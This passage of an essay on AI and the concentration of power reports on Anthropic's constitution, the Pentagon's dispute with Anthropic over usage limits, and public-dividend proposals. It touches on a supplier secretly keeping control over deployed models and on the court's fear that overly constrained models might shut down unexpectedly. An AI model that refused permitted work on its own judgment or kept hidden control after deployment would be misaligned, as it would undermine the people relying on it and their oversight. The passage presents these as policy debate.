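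Congress could adopt many of these rules through the annual defence and intelligence bills, which it has to pass. It also has a motive to do so when the president belongs to the other party, as will be the case from January 2027. A legislature that the ruler controls would have neither the motive nor the independence to enforce them.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon

Anthropic has tried to make AI refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as some soldiers and officials have in the past. In the constitution it published in January 2026 for its AI model, Claude, the company observes that people seizing power this way have needed many others to cooperate. It wants Claude to withhold that cooperation, even from Anthropic, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process or by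 fraud and coercion, whether courts and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

One of the few absolute rules in Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. The rule covers only flagrant cases. A request for a list of people at a demonstration is not obviously part of such an attempt, so Claude has to use its judgement, and models do not always refuse when their developers intend them to. The constitution is also written for Anthropic's general models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

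The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, objected to a simpler kind of limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The department's terms of use always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

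Amodei argued that mass surveillance of Americans is legal only where the law has not caught up with AI, and that current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets on their own. But he accepted that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable.

The department replied that it had no interest in either use, but said a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Common Dreams quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as refusing to let "ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. If they did, the department had reason to worry that a call might go unanswered.

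On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage US systems. Three days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that it was essential to national security.

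Two courts have since disagreed about the supply chain label, which Hegseth applied under two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the label under one law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

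On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former officials supported the request in a brief, warning that the ruling threatens all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government.

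The limits in the contract could not have stopped the department from doing anything. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude, and cannot change a model or shut it down once the department has it. A limit built into the model during training would be much harder to ignore. But *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the appeals court majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". So the limits most likely to work are also the ones a government has most reason to treat as sabotage.

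The department also had alternatives to Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that there were many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department expected to complete that move the following month. In selectorate theory's terms, Anthropic was a replaceable supporter. The quality of its models gave it some leverage, since officials kept discussing how to use its newer Mythos model after the ban. But one developer's limits will protect the public only if the other capable developers adopt them too.

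AI developers' employees might help to prevent this. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could pledge not to work on certain uses of AI, which would give them influence because they are expensive and hard to replace. Employees of OpenAI and Google have already filed a brief in support of Anthropic. Their leverage will shrink, though, as AI does more of their work.

### Who should set the limits?

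Anthropic's critics object to an unelected company deciding what a government may do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but does not accept that a supplier of essential AI may keep control over lawful military uses. Anthropic partly agrees. It wrote in a later statement that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and described its two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use.

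The objection is a good reason to put such limits into law, where voters can change them. It is a weaker reason for companies to accept any lawful use in the meantime, because there is little law on either subject and the branch of government that wants the technology also writes the directive on autonomous weapons. If a company refuses to supply something, the government can still buy it elsewhere or ask Congress for the power to compel the company to supply it. A company that secretly keeps control of what it has sold is a greater danger, and auditors would have to check for that whatever the contract allowed.

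Others worry that democracies will restrict their own use of AI while autocracies do not. Forethought concedes that protecting democracy "only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition", and prefers safeguards that do not seriously slow AI adoption.

Some safeguards would weaken a country's defense much more than others. Buying Americans' location records in bulk does little to defend the country against a foreign army, and a ban on armed police robots takes no weapons from soldiers. Splitting command among several people is riskier, because it can delay a response when minutes matter. A complete ban on autonomous weapons would do the most damage if a rival ignored it, since a human operator who must approve every shot may be too slow against machines that need no approval. National defense is therefore a strong objection to some limits on warfare, but a weak one to most limits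 on what a government may do at home.

### A claim on the economy

If AI does most of the work, citizens could keep some economic power by owning part of the economy. Suppose an automated economy produces $100,000 per person a year and 60% of that is profit. A public fund that owned a quarter of all companies would earn $15,000 per person, which it could pay out as a dividend. A guaranteed income paid from taxes could provide the same amount without giving people any ownership.

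AI companies could also promise in advance to give away a share of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such a "windfall clause" in 2020, which might apply, for instance, to a company whose profits exceeded 1% of the world's economic output. That is now over a trillion dollars a year, several times the annual profit any company has made. A company gives up little by making this promise today, but somebody would have to enforce it after the company had become richer than most states.

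None of this replaces the leverage of workers, because people who live on a dividend have no work to withhold. A large public fund could make matters worse, because whoever controls the government would control an income that does not depend on taxpayers, as in an oil state. Shares in individual accounts, with votes in how companies are run, would spread that control more widely, but the shares would still depend on courts that protect property against the government. "The Intelligence Curse" puts more hope in AI that makes people more productive, so that they remain worth paying, though this works only as long as people add something that machines can't.

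Alaska has the longest experience with a public dividend. Its voters set up an oil fund in 1976 and protected the principal in the state constitution, and nearly every resident has received a yearly payment since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, cutting it to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has mostly kept it below the amount set by the old formula.
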